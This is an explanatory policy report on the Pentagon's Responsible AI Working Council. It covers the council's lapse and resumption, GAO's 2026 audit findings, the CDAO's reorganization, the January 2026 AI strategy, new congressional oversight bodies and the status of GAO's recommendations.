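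Changes at the CDAO may have helped restart the meetings. According to CDAO (2025), the office moved to Research and Engineering on 14 August, effective immediately, and a new supervisor often asks what committees an office runs. But reorganizations also tend to disrupt meetings, and MeriTalk reported that Palmieri was due to leave that month and that Wade Yamada from the Army staff would become acting deputy at the end of it. If the council met in the first two weeks of August, it resumed before the move.

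GAO's audit may also have prompted the council's return. EconoTimes reports that GAO surveyed 10 components about their AI oversight between 12 June and 14 August 2025. Some of those components had seats on the council. Questions from congressional auditors could easily have reminded officials that the department's forum on Responsible AI had not met for months, and those who expected to discuss it with GAO would have had good reason to call a meeting. This explanation is based only on the timing, and no official is reported to have given it. The audit was also already under way when the meetings stopped, so it had not been enough to keep the council meeting.

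## What did the services and agencies go without during the gap?

Officials from four components told GAO that during the gap they ran into Responsible AI problems that "would have benefited from collaboration." Bot Mutiny, which quotes the phrase from the audit report, describes two of the cases, one from the Joint Staff and one from the Air Force. The 2021 memo guaranteed both organizations seats on the council.

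### The Joint Staff and the Air Force

Joint Staff officials said they had trouble coordinating work from the Pathway. The Joint Staff supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking military officer, and much of its work is getting the services to agree. One of its Pathway tasks was a memorandum on changes to the process for setting requirements (line 4.1.1). The services draft the requirements for many of their own systems, so the Joint Staff would need to know whether a proposed change made sense to each of them. It could have collected those reactions at a single council meeting, but without one, its staff would have had to contact each service separately and reconcile the replies. Bot Mutiny does not name the tasks that caused trouble, so the memorandum may not have been one of them.

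The Air Force had trouble getting practices from other components while it was building its own structure for governing AI. Borrowing rules that already work elsewhere saves time when designing such a structure, which has to specify who approves a risky system, how much evidence a project team must submit first, and who can order the system shut off.

Other components probably had the practices the Air Force wanted. When GAO surveyed ten components in the summer of 2025, nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to. At least eight besides the Air Force therefore had some experience to share.

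The Space Force was doing similar work at the same time. Its *USSF Data and AI FY2025 Strategic Action Plan* (March 2025) set a deadline of the end of June to publish a memo and guidebook on who is responsible for managing data and AI at each stage of their use. The service also planned a governance meeting for the same quarter to encourage collaboration and align priorities, but only within the Space Force.

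The officials were describing their own work, so their statements are good evidence of the difficulties but weaker evidence that the council would have solved them. The Air Force did not need a committee to ask the Army for a document, and the council had no power to make a reluctant member share one. When an auditor asks about collaboration, officials may also find it easy to blame their own delays on a lapsed committee in another office. Still, both complaints are specific and concern exactly the work the department had assigned to the council.

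Neither Bot Mutiny nor EconoTimes gives the number of components GAO asked. That total would help show whether nearly all of them missed the council, as four out of five would suggest, or most managed without it, as four out of fifteen would.

The department also had trouble sharing lessons for reasons unrelated to the council's schedule. In a separate review of how agencies buy AI, GAO found that defense officials were not prepared to contribute to a government-wide online repository of knowledge about buying AI, because department policy did not require them to collect lessons learned. GAO warned that agencies could therefore miss useful contract terms on data rights or testing. Council members can pass on only what someone in their component has noticed and remembered, so regular meetings would have helped less than they should have.

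CDAO officials told GAO that the office's Capabilities and Development branch "plans to" gather and share lessons from Responsible AI tools and best practices across the department. That wording comes from the October 2026 audit report, so the branch was apparently still planning this more than a year after the gap ended.

### The survey of ten components

GAO ran its survey from 12 June to 14 August 2025 and asked each component about a single AI use case, meaning a specific situation in which it uses AI. The sample consisted of:

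- five services: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps;
- three defense agencies: the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (which analyzes imagery and maps) and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (which works against weapons of mass destruction);
- two combatant commands: Special Operations Command and Cyber Command.

The Joint Staff was not in the sample, so at least one of the four accounts of missed collaboration came from outside the survey. The cases included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, software that can carry out a series of steps toward a goal with little supervision.

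EconoTimes and Bot Mutiny report these results:

| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Applying the governance tenet | All ten had taken at least one step |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had established them in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to establish them in guidance |
| Continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
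| Operational risks | Six said their offices had identified them; four said they had not |
| Requirements for the system | Four said none matched the Responsible AI tenets |

The components had made more progress setting up committees than applying the tenets to particular systems. Nearly all had an oversight body or were creating one, but four of the ten systems had no requirements that matched the tenets. Requirements are harder to ignore because testers check the finished system against them, while an oversight body can meet without changing what a contractor has to deliver.

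The answers on requirements fall short of the department's own policy. The 2021 memo, which MeriTalk quotes, calls for Responsible AI in "all applicable AI requirements," including those that the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a senior military panel, approves for use across the services. The word "applicable" leaves room for exceptions. Some offices may also have written sensible requirements for accuracy or security without connecting them to Responsible AI, so their systems could be better than their answers suggest. The count of four does not distinguish these offices from any that left the subject out altogether.

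The three "did not know" answers are more worrying than they may appear. Monitoring matters because an AI system can perform well in tests and then get worse as conditions change. A system trained to recognize vehicles in desert images, for example, may make more mistakes over snow. If nobody is checking its outputs, the first person to notice a mistake could be an analyst who has already relied on it. But the answers don't necessarily mean there was no monitoring plan. The person who filled in the survey may not have worked on that part of the program, or the system may have been too far from deployment for anyone to have decided how to monitor it.

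Two written responses describe problems that a working council could have discussed:

- **The Marine Corps** said Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. The intelligence agencies and Cyber Command do much of their work on classified networks and may have had the same problem. The council could not have installed the tools itself, but several leads raising the issue together would have given the CDAO a stronger reason to do so.
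- **The Air Force** said its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency in their data, algorithms or characteristics. This makes it hard to follow the "traceable" principle. Components often buy from the same companies, so one that had negotiated better access could have shown the others its contract language.

### How much the survey reveals about the gap

The survey was open for 64 days, at least 50 of which fell within the gap. The exact number depends on when in August the council resumed. The survey gives a rare picture of AI oversight in the components while the council was not meeting. It closed on the day that Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the CDAO's reorganization, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

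But GAO asked these questions only once, so its results can't show whether oversight got better or worse while the council was idle. If GAO had found only one system without matching requirements in the summer of 2024, the rise to four would have been a reason to suspect that the gap weakened oversight, whereas a drop from six would have meant that oversight improved.

Offices usually settle a system's requirements well before it enters use, sometimes years before. For some of the four systems without matching requirements, they may have done so while the council was still meeting, or before Hicks created it. The gap could more easily have affected decisions about monitoring, which an office can make or change late in a program.

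Four of the ten components (the three defense agencies and Cyber Command) had no guaranteed seat on the council. The missed meetings would have made little direct difference to any of the four that had not joined.

GAO warned that the sample cannot be used to estimate how common these problems are across the department. The ten cases are less than 3 percent of the 378 that the department had reported by February 2026, and CDAO officials thought the true total was probably higher. The results also do not represent each of the ten components as a whole, since the Army's answer about one system may not apply to its others. EconoTimes reports that the audit's case summaries reflect information up to March 2026, so some may include changes made after the council resumed.

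Officials said the gap led to extra effort and difficulty in finding help. Neither Bot Mutiny nor EconoTimes reports that any AI system failed, or that anyone was harmed, because the council did not meet. The effects of such a gap are rarely visible in a particular system. If two services write different rules for the same product, both sets of rules may work acceptably for years, and when one does fail, investigators are unlikely to trace the failure to the council's missed meetings.

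### The unfinished lines of effort

CDAO documentation showed 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort (45 percent) as incomplete in April 2026, nearly four years after Hicks signed the plan.

The department seems to have expected faster progress. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), a commentary on the audit, attributes three targets to the department's strategic management plan for fiscal year 2025, which ended on 30 September 2025. The table converts the targets into lines of effort, rounded to the nearest whole line.

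| Date | Target share complete | Approximate number of lines |
|---|---|---|
| End of fiscal year 2024 (September 2024) | 56 percent | 36 |
| End of fiscal year 2025 (September 2025) | 76 percent | 49 |
| End of fiscal year 2026 (September 2026) | 84 percent | 54 |

If Bureaucracy Times has the targets right, the department was still about one line short of its September 2024 goal in April 2026. That goal fell due just before the council stopped meeting. If the department met it on time, it made no net progress over the next 19 months, and the gap would look harmful because it covers a large part of that period. If the department had finished only 20 lines by September 2024, it was already far behind while the council was meeting and completed another 15 afterward, so the gap would look almost irrelevant. The number of lines complete in September 2024 would help to decide between these two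 accounts.

Even a clear slowdown would have several possible causes. The DoD Office of Inspector General warned in November 2024 that the CDAO's roles and responsibilities were "not clearly defined to DoD stakeholders," which could have delayed any task that involved more than one office. Departures from the CDAO, its reorganization and its unfilled Responsible AI posts could also have slowed the work. The council had been meeting again for about eight months by the April count, so some of the delay may have occurred after the gap.

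The count is also rough because the lines differ so much in size. Bureaucracy Times reports that GAO found the CDAO tracked whether tasks were complete but had not developed metrics for the implementation of Responsible AI itself. The department could therefore finish a testing guide and mark the line done without finding out whether any program used it.

The total also does not show whose work was late. The CDAO has a part in more than 40 of the 64 lines. At most 23 lines do not involve it, so at least six of the 29 unfinished lines must. The Responsible AI leads have a part in more than 20 lines and could in principle have finished all of them, since only 29 of the 64 were unfinished.

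## What has changed around the council since August 2025?

Almost nothing is on record about what the council has done since it resumed in August 2025. Neither Bot Mutiny nor EconoTimes reports how often it has met, who attends or what it has produced. The department does not appear to have published a list of members or any guidance in the council's name. Bot Mutiny quotes GAO's warning that the council "is at risk of lapsing again," which suggests the council was still meeting when the auditors finished in October 2026.

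The council's current membership would be especially useful to know. The Pathway directed the council to bring in the Responsible AI leads, and the components named leads, but no public list shows whether those leads are now members.

Outsiders have less chance of finding out what has happened to the council than they did a year ago. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence." The new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). On 13 November the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office and said its programs would continue. The announcement, as reported in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), does not mention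 Responsible AI. The Pathway, the CDAO's directive and GAO's audit all use the older term, AI.

The office redesigned its website at the same time. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the leadership page listed only Cameron Stanley, who heads the office, and the principal deputy, Andy Mapes, although earlier versions had named other officials. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven, so they are unlikely to volunteer who chairs the council. This is not evidence that the council has stopped meeting again.

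### The CDAO's move to Research and Engineering

The CDAO, which runs the council, had reported directly to the Deputy Secretary since Hicks created the post. On 14 August 2025, in the same month that the council resumed, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the office under Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, giving him "authority, direction, and control" over it, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon’s AI enterprise*. The Congressional Research Service calls the change "an effective demotion."

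Feinberg wanted one official to oversee AI from research to use in the field. The memo also asked Michael to work out who should manage and fund Maven and the large data platform Advana. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it’s ‘demoting AI’* (2025), a defense official promised that the move "will not create additional review layers or bureaucratic processes."

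Former officials were less sure. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was the JAIC's first director, said the message to the force was that AI "isn't a priority." Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon policy official, called demoting AI "pretty risky at this point in history." Both worried mainly that the military would adopt AI too slowly. But their objection is also relevant to the council, because members have more reason to attend its meetings and follow its advice when the office behind it has the Deputy Secretary's attention.

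Their concern has a precedent. The Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the military buy commercial technology, also once reported to Research and Engineering. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior defense officials reportedly said that this arrangement "impeded its influence," and Congress later ordered the unit's director to report directly to the Secretary. The service suggested that Congress could consider the same change for the CDAO. But in January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth put the unit under Michael's operational lead, alongside the CDAO, according to the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW’s Innovation Ecosystem*.

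### What the move did to the reporting chain

Nobody seems to have rewritten the Pathway's reporting chain, which ran from the leads to the council, then to the four-star governing council, and then to the Deputy Secretary. But the officer responsible for both councils now works for an under secretary.

Suppose the leads find that contractors keep refusing to document their training data, and want the acquisition office to change its standard contracts. Before August 2025, the CDAO could take the request to the Deputy Secretary, who could order the acquisition office to act. Now the request would normally go to Michael first. Michael and the head of the acquisition office are both under secretaries, so Michael can only negotiate with that office or pass the request up. This kind of dispute now takes an extra step, though the defense official may be right that the move added no formal review.

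Michael has regular contact with Feinberg, who asked for monthly updates on the realignment. Michael could include a problem from the council in those updates if he thought it important enough.

The governing council probably still exists formally. FedScoop's *Pentagon elevates key AI governance body* reported that it replaced a JAIC-led three-star steering group in 2022, and the CDAO's directive of November 2024 provides for it. Feinberg ordered Michael to recommend updates to that directive within 120 days, or by 12 December 2025, according to DefenseScoop, and within three months according to Breaking Defense. No revised directive seems to have appeared, and GAO still cited the 2024 directive in October 2026 when it described the CDAO's responsibilities.

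It is harder to tell whether the governing council still meets. The last public evidence is the CDAO's own statement in late 2024 that it was convening the group regularly. In November 2026 the Pentagon did not give Vincent an updated account of how the office is organized. If the governing council has lapsed too, the working council has lost the senior body that was supposed to hear its problems.

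### Ten posts, three people

Bot Mutiny traces the CDAO's ten Responsible AI positions, including one for an AI ethicist, to a 2023 resourcing memo. It is unclear whether the ethicist was among the three people in those positions by February 2026. CDAO officials told GAO that the office was "unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing" while it restructured after the move. The restructuring had by then lasted about six months, and Feinberg's memo had set no date for the transition to end.

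CDAO officials told GAO that the Responsible AI Division "was tasked with" speeding up AI adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, and with removing policy barriers. The past tense may mean that the restructuring has changed the division's work, or it may just be GAO's phrasing. The CDAO's Policy Branch, which plans to write or adjust AI policy, and its Capabilities and Development Branch also work on responsible AI.

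The division's potential workload has also grown. The department launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 to offer commercial AI models to about three million personnel, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Its users will presumably have questions about permitted uses, and the division wrote the department's guidance on generative AI.

The posts are vacant even though the department has been trying to hire AI staff. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the whole department to use special hiring and pay authorities to bring technical talent into AI roles faster, and gave components 60 days to submit hiring plans. The CDAO might have been able to use those authorities to fill some of the seven empty posts, although an ethicist may not count as technical talent. The officials' forecast therefore seems to reflect, at least in part, a decision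 about which AI jobs matter most.

Three people can run a council, since setting a date, collecting agenda items and writing up the members' decisions might take a few days per meeting. But officials attributed the earlier lapse to other priorities, and a team with 30 percent of its authorized staff will have to choose between priorities more often.

### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) set out its current AI strategy in a six-page memo from Hegseth dated 9 January. This is probably the strategy Feinberg told Michael to prepare in August. It is meant to make the military an "AI-first" force "across all components." Components are to ask how they would have designed a process if today's AI had existed at the time, and then rebuild it that way, rather than just add AI to existing work.

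Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" are supposed to show how this is done. Swarm Forge, for example, pairs elite combat units with technology companies to test ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). Each project has one leader, who must show progress to Feinberg and Michael every month.

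Several of the memo's orders affect responsible AI, the council's subject. Most of the deadlines are set in days or months from the memo's date, and the table converts them to calendar dates.

| Order | Who must carry it out | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Name an AI Integration Lead to develop AI and ways of fighting together | Each service chief and combatant commander | 8 February 2026 |
| Set benchmarks for the objectivity of AI models | CDAO | 9 April 2026 |
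| Put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services | Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment | 8 July 2026 |
| Give a first demonstration of each Pace-Setting Project with its users | Project leaders | 9 July 2026 |
| Bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo | CDAO | None |

The AI Integration Leads form a second network of officials alongside the Responsible AI leads. A small command might give both jobs to the same person, who would then have to push for faster adoption and also report its risks. That could work well because the person would know the systems, but the Responsible AI work could get only the time left over from the adoption work.

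Hegseth also told Michael to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not imposed by law. In a speech that month, Hegseth listed "test and evaluation" among the areas where barriers would now count as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The Pathway and the memo that created the council are department policy, so the board could presumably waive requirements that come only from them. There is no public evidence that it has done so. Michael now supervises both the office that runs the council and the board that could set aside the council's recommendations.

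### What "Responsible AI" now means

Hegseth dealt with Responsible AI in one paragraph near the end of the memo, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism." The paragraph bars models with "ideological 'tuning'" that keeps them from giving objectively truthful answers, and requires models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications."

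An AI company's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its model, which might include work on weapons. If the department built a planning system on that model, it could find that the policy prohibited something the law allowed. An "any lawful use" clause is meant to prevent this. The Pentagon fell out with the AI company Anthropic over contract terms in February 2026.

GAO reads Hegseth's paragraph as clarifying that Responsible AI "is to utilize models free from usage policy constraints." The paragraph concerns what vendors may restrict, whereas the 2020 principles concern the department's own conduct, including its judgment, its testing and its ability to shut a system off. The memo neither repeats nor cancels those principles, and GAO still defines Responsible AI as the approach that puts them into practice, so the term now has two official descriptions.

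The order to align existing guidance could eventually settle the matter. Parts of the Pathway fit the strategy poorly. For example, one line of effort requires vendors to supply training and manuals before a system enters use, whereas Hegseth wants the latest models in service within 30 days of public release. The CDAO could resolve this by asking for shorter manuals, exempting model updates or dropping the requirement. The Responsible AI leads would be sensible people to consult, and the CDAO could consult them together through the council. No public document shows that the CDAO has revised the Pathway or asked the council for advice on revising it.

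### The argument over speed

The department argues that military AI is a race and that delay carries its own risks. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." GovCIO Media quotes Michael as saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era." The argument has merit, because troops waiting two years for a thoroughly reviewed tool have to fight without it, and an adversary may not wait. Hegseth also expects operators to find faults quickly by using the systems, with developers gathering feedback "within days not years."

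Hegseth did not define "alignment" in that sentence. AI researchers use the word for whether a system pursues the goals its makers intended, but in an office it can mean agreement among the people involved. If he meant the second, he was arguing directly against waiting for bodies like the council to agree.

In *The NDAA*, a legal commentary, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) object that the memo "seemingly prized speed above all else." They contrast it with a provision on the security of AI systems that Congress had passed in December 2025. That provision directs the department to weigh the drawbacks of slowing down against the benefit of reducing risk, which allows for cases where slowing down is the better choice.

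Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) criticizes the memo for leaving out the ethical principles and argues that the "any lawful use" standard could leave commanders confused about whether they still need "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. The second criticism is overstated, because a contract clause restricts what a company can forbid and does not cancel the department's own rules. The standing directive on autonomous weapons, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," and Hegseth's memo did not withdraw it. The objection would be stronger if the CDAO used the alignment order to weaken such rules.

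The Pathway argues that trust speeds adoption, which leads to a different answer from Hegseth's. The disagreement is partly about facts. Waiving requirements will help if most delays come from paperwork, but waiving tests will make delays worse if they come from operators who switch a tool off after it fails them. The strategy's measures may not be enough to show which cause is the main one. Hegseth ordered the CDAO to track deployment speed, usage and effects on the mission, but did not ask for a count of failures or of systems that nobody monitors after release.

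The White House has since put more emphasis on control. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that also calls for faster adoption. The memorandum directs agencies to make sure the systems they field are "robust, steerable, controllable" and to keep clear lines of accountability, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). These requirements are close to the 2020 principles, so the council could discuss them without appearing to resist the administration.

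### New oversight bodies from Congress

In the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, Congress created two bodies whose work overlaps with the council's. The act, which sets defense policy each year, became law on 18 December 2025. Both bodies have a firmer legal basis than the council, but neither is permanent.

| | Responsible AI Working Council | Cross-functional team | AI Futures Steering Committee |
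|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Department memo and the Pathway | Section 1533 of the act | Section 1535 of the act |
| Led by | CDAO | CDAO | Deputy Secretary and Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Deadline to set it up | None | 1 June 2026 | 1 April 2026 |
| Required meetings | None specified | None specified | At least every three months |
| End date | None | 31 December 2030 | 31 December 2027 |

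The cross-functional team more closely resembles the council. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires the team to write a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models and to match the depth of each assessment to the risk of the use. The Pathway had already called for similar risk judgments from the CDAO and the Responsible AI leads. The team must also set up "mechanisms for collaboration between components" on developing, testing and deploying models, which is close to the council's own role.

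The framework must cover compliance with ethical principles, which the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* interprets as the department's own. Congress wrote this requirement into law three weeks before Hegseth issued a memo that left out ethical principles. The Barrier Removal Board can waive only requirements that do not come from law, so it cannot waive this one.

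The team includes AI and information officers from every combatant command, while the 2021 memo guaranteed a council seat to only one of those commands, Special Operations Command. Congress did not reserve places on the team for the General Counsel, the privacy and civil liberties office or the director of operational testing, all of whom had seats on the council, but the Secretary can add them.

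The team's required assessments will also miss some systems, because they apply only to "major" ones, which must have at least 500 users a year. A targeting aid used by 40 specialists would not qualify, however serious its mistakes. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. The council has no such threshold, so its members could still discuss these smaller systems.

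The steering committee works at a much higher level. Under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), its members include the services' second-ranking officers and several under secretaries. Its job is to prepare the department for AI more advanced than any that now exists, including artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Its strategy must include "ethical, policy, and technical guardrails" that preserve human decision-making. The committee overlaps more with the four-star governing council than with the working council, and it gives the Deputy Secretary a regular meeting on AI policy that does not depend on the CDAO's place in the hierarchy.

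It is unclear whether either body exists. Basumallik and colleagues found no public material, as of 30 June 2026, showing that the department had set up the steering committee by the April deadline or that the committee had met. The law does not require an announcement, so the lack of public material proves little. In early March, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth about the committee's importance for competition with China and asked for a staff briefing within 60 days, according to his office's *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). The steering committee's first report is due on 31 January 2027, and the department must publish the unclassified part.

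The department must brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of setting up the cross-functional team, but it does not have to tell the public. Basumallik and colleagues do not report whether that briefing took place. Neither Bot Mutiny nor EconoTimes mentions the team in its summary of GAO's audit.

If the team is at work, it competes with the council for the same office's time. Congress expects the team's framework by 1 June 2027 and the assessments of major systems by 1 January 2028, while the council has no deadlines. The CDAO could use council meetings to test drafts of the framework with the people who will have to apply it. Alternatively, it could let the team replace the council, but then the department would need another forum to coordinate the parts of the Pathway that have little to do with assessing models, such as training and career paths.

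## What did GAO recommend, and what did the Pentagon agree to?

In its October 2026 audit report, GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and that it address the shortage of Responsible AI staff. The department agreed to both recommendations by email. EconoTimes reported on 24 October that GAO listed both as open. There was no public sign of a charter by late November.

### The charter

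GAO recommends on the first page of its audit report that the CDAO "define roles, responsibilities, and meeting frequency" for the forum where officials discuss and resolve Responsible AI issues. GAO does not use the word "charter" there, but Bot Mutiny and Oliverio both report that the recommendation calls for one. GAO lets the CDAO decide how often the council should meet.

Bot Mutiny reports that GAO addressed both recommendations to the Secretary of Defense, who would have to ensure that the CDAO carried them out. Two of GAO's 2023 recommendations on the department's AI workforce took the same form, beginning "The Secretary of Defense should ensure the CDAO," according to GAO's page on that audit.

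The Pathway gave the CDAO, which runs the council, the job of approving the council's charter, so the Secretary does not have to sign it. Neither Bot Mutiny nor EconoTimes reports that GAO asked for approval from anyone more senior. Because the CDAO can both write and approve the charter, this should be one of the easier recommendations to carry out, though the office could already do both in 2022.

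GAO warned that without a charter the council "is at risk of lapsing again." This prediction is based on a single lapse, but it is reasonable because officials blamed that lapse on competing work and do not expect to hire more people to do it.

### The workforce

GAO's other recommendation is that the CDAO "take action to address Responsible AI workforce needs" so that the department can meet its own objectives. Oliverio reports that GAO said staff shortages had kept the CDAO from doing more on Responsible AI.

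The wording lets the department fill the seven vacant posts, borrow people from other offices, or conclude that the division needs fewer people than the 2023 resourcing memo authorized. GAO would then have to decide whether the action was enough.

The department's agreement is also hard to reconcile with the CDAO officials' forecast about hiring. The department may have changed its mind by the time it replied, or it may plan to meet the need without hiring. There is little sign of new senior hiring in the office. An anonymous source told Vincent in November 2026 that several senior roles there were unfilled, though the source did not mention the Responsible AI Division.

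Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that Responsible AI should be considered "the same as operationally effective AI," since good testing helps operators understand what a system can and cannot do. This argument for staffing the work does not depend on ethics. It is close to the reasoning in the Pathway, and it may persuade leaders who care most about speed.

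### The suggestion to Congress

GAO also suggested that Congress consider directing the department to carry out earlier GAO recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce. Bot Mutiny reports that those recommendations were still open in May 2026. GAO calls such a suggestion a "matter for congressional consideration" and counts these matters along with its open recommendations to agencies, as it did in *Getting Closure on Our Recommendations* (2016).

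The suggestion does not cover the charter. GAO presumably wanted to give the department a chance to act on the new recommendations first. The older ones date from March 2022 and December 2023, so GAO has had years to see whether the department would act on them.

### An email without a date

According to Bot Mutiny, the department commented on the audit in an email indicating "concurrence with both of our recommendations." Neither Bot Mutiny nor EconoTimes reports that the email came with a plan, a responsible official or a deadline. EconoTimes reports that GAO set no completion date.

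A missing plan is not unusual at this stage. After the December 2023 audit of the AI workforce, the department took until August 2024 to give GAO a corrective action plan, which lists what an agency will do about each recommendation and by when. The department had responded to that audit in more detail, though, with written comments that partially agreed and proposed revisions to the recommendations, which GAO then clarified. Proposing revisions requires at least some thought about what the work would involve. A short email of agreement could mean that the department found nothing to dispute, or that nobody had looked closely at what it was agreeing to.

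Concurrence puts the department on record as agreeing that it should act, which makes it awkward to argue later that the council needs no charter. But it does not legally require the department to write one.

### What the law requires next

When GAO makes a recommendation to the head of an agency such as the department, federal law requires that person to send a written statement on the "action taken or planned" before the 181st day after the report, according to the text of the law in LegalFix's *§ 720. Agency reports*. This applies whether or not the agency agreed with the recommendation. For an audit report dated 14 October 2026, the last day is 12 April 2027.

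The statement must go to:

- GAO;
- the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs;
- the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform;
- the committees with jurisdiction over the program, which here would include the two Armed Services Committees.

The agency sends a statement to the Appropriations Committees, which control spending, with its first budget request made more than 180 days after the report. If its next request reaches Congress before mid-April 2027, the statement will come with the request after that.

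A plan is enough to satisfy this law, so the Secretary could comply by writing that the CDAO intends to issue a charter in 2028. Even so, that statement would probably give Congress the first charter date it could hold the department to.

The GAO-IG Act also requires agencies to report each year on their open GAO recommendations in their budget justifications. When GAO checked the justifications for fiscal year 2024, 16 of 24 agencies had both included the elements it was looking for and followed the submission process.

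### How GAO closes a recommendation

A recommendation stays open until GAO marks it "Closed-implemented" or "Closed-not implemented," according to GAO's *Recommendations* web page. GAO asks each agency about its progress at least once a year and posts what it learns in a public database. Its analysts also update entries when they do related work, GAO explains in *Implementing GAO Recommendations and Audit Follow-up*, an article in INTOSAI Journal, which is written for government auditors.

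EconoTimes reports that GAO will update the two new entries after it confirms what the department has done. GAO routinely uses almost the same sentence for unrelated recommendations to the Pentagon, so readers can't infer anything from it about progress on the charter.

GAO decides whether an agency's action meets the intent of a recommendation. Its March 2022 audit of the Pentagon's AI strategy made seven recommendations. The Pentagon agreed with all of them, and GAO has closed six as implemented.

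| What GAO asked for in 2022 | What the department did | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Include all the characteristics of a comprehensive strategy in future AI strategies | Issued a new data and AI strategy in November 2023 | Closed |
| Set procedures for reviewing the strategy periodically | Described an annual review in guidance of March 2024 | Closed |
| Make a roadmap for an inventory of AI projects and budgets | Produced one after the White House budget office asked for a plan to capture AI investments | Closed |
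| Define outcomes and performance indicators for AI work | Covered them in the 2023 strategy and the 2024 guidance | Closed |
| Plan the rollout of the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for building AI | Merged parts of it into the data platform Advana and ended support for the rest | Closed |
| Establish common AI terminology | Issued a memo on vocabulary in September 2023 | Closed |
| Define who does what when components collaborate on AI | Issued the CDAO's charter in November 2024; a broader directive is unfinished | Open |

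GAO was flexible about how the department met its recommendations. It accepted a roadmap that the department had written for someone else, and it closed the recommendation on the Joint Common Foundation after the department had abandoned the platform and built alternatives. GAO might therefore accept something not titled "charter" if it set out the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule. It might even accept a different forum with written rules, such as the cross-functional team that Congress created in December 2025, if the department could show that the team did the council's job.

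GAO closed its recommendation on periodic reviews after the department wrote down a process for annual reviews, and its explanation doesn't mention any review that had taken place. If GAO treats the charter recommendation the same way, it could close it once the charter is signed, before anyone knows whether the council is keeping to its schedule.

### The recommendation still open from 2022

In 2022, GAO recommended that the Deputy Secretary issue guidance and agreements defining the roles of the services and other organizations that collaborate on AI. Officials told GAO at the time they were already working on it. It is the only 2022 recommendation still unfinished, and the closest in subject to the charter.

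In September 2024 officials expected to publish the CDAO's charter by October, followed by a "Capstone Directive" that would define the components' roles. The charter came out in November. The directive had not appeared by August 2025, when the department moved the CDAO under Research and Engineering and ordered changes to the charter. In August 2026 officials told GAO they were still coordinating both documents and estimated that they would finish by April 2027, five years after GAO made a recommendation with which the department fully agreed.

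The comparison is somewhat unfair because a directive that assigns duties to the Army and the Navy needs their agreement, and every affected office can object to a draft. The council's charter would govern one advisory group, and a single office can approve it.

The CDAO may prefer to finish its own revised charter and the capstone before writing rules for a working group that falls under both. Officials may have had the same preference in 2022. The department has not publicly said that it will wait. If it does wait, the council is unlikely to have a charter before the spring of 2027, and any further delay to the capstone would delay the council's charter too.

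### The 2023 workforce recommendations

GAO found in December 2023 that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs needed AI skills. GAO made three recommendations. None is closed, although GAO counts one as partially addressed.

| What GAO asked for in 2023 | The department's plan of August 2024 | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Assign responsibility for defining and identifying the AI workforce | Issue guidance that establishes and identifies AI officers in the components, and appoint managers for the civilian AI workforce | End of March 2027 |
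| Set a timeline for the remaining steps | Label AI jobs in the personnel databases | September 2026 |
| Make the personnel plan consistent with other department plans | Said it had better aligned the plan for fiscal years 2024 and 2025 with the others | Reported as done |

GAO gave partial credit for the personnel plan because it includes trial programs for hiring AI talent, with measures such as how long hiring takes. It withheld full credit because the department's plans still used different terms for the same people. One plan referred to an "innovation workforce" and to "digital talent," and both groups include AI staff. GAO had already closed a recommendation on terminology because the department had issued its memo on common vocabulary.

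The department had sent GAO nothing further by September 2025, and the workforce recommendations were still open in May 2026. The September 2026 target for labeling jobs has passed, with no public evidence that the department met it. According to the August 2024 plan, the work needed more money.

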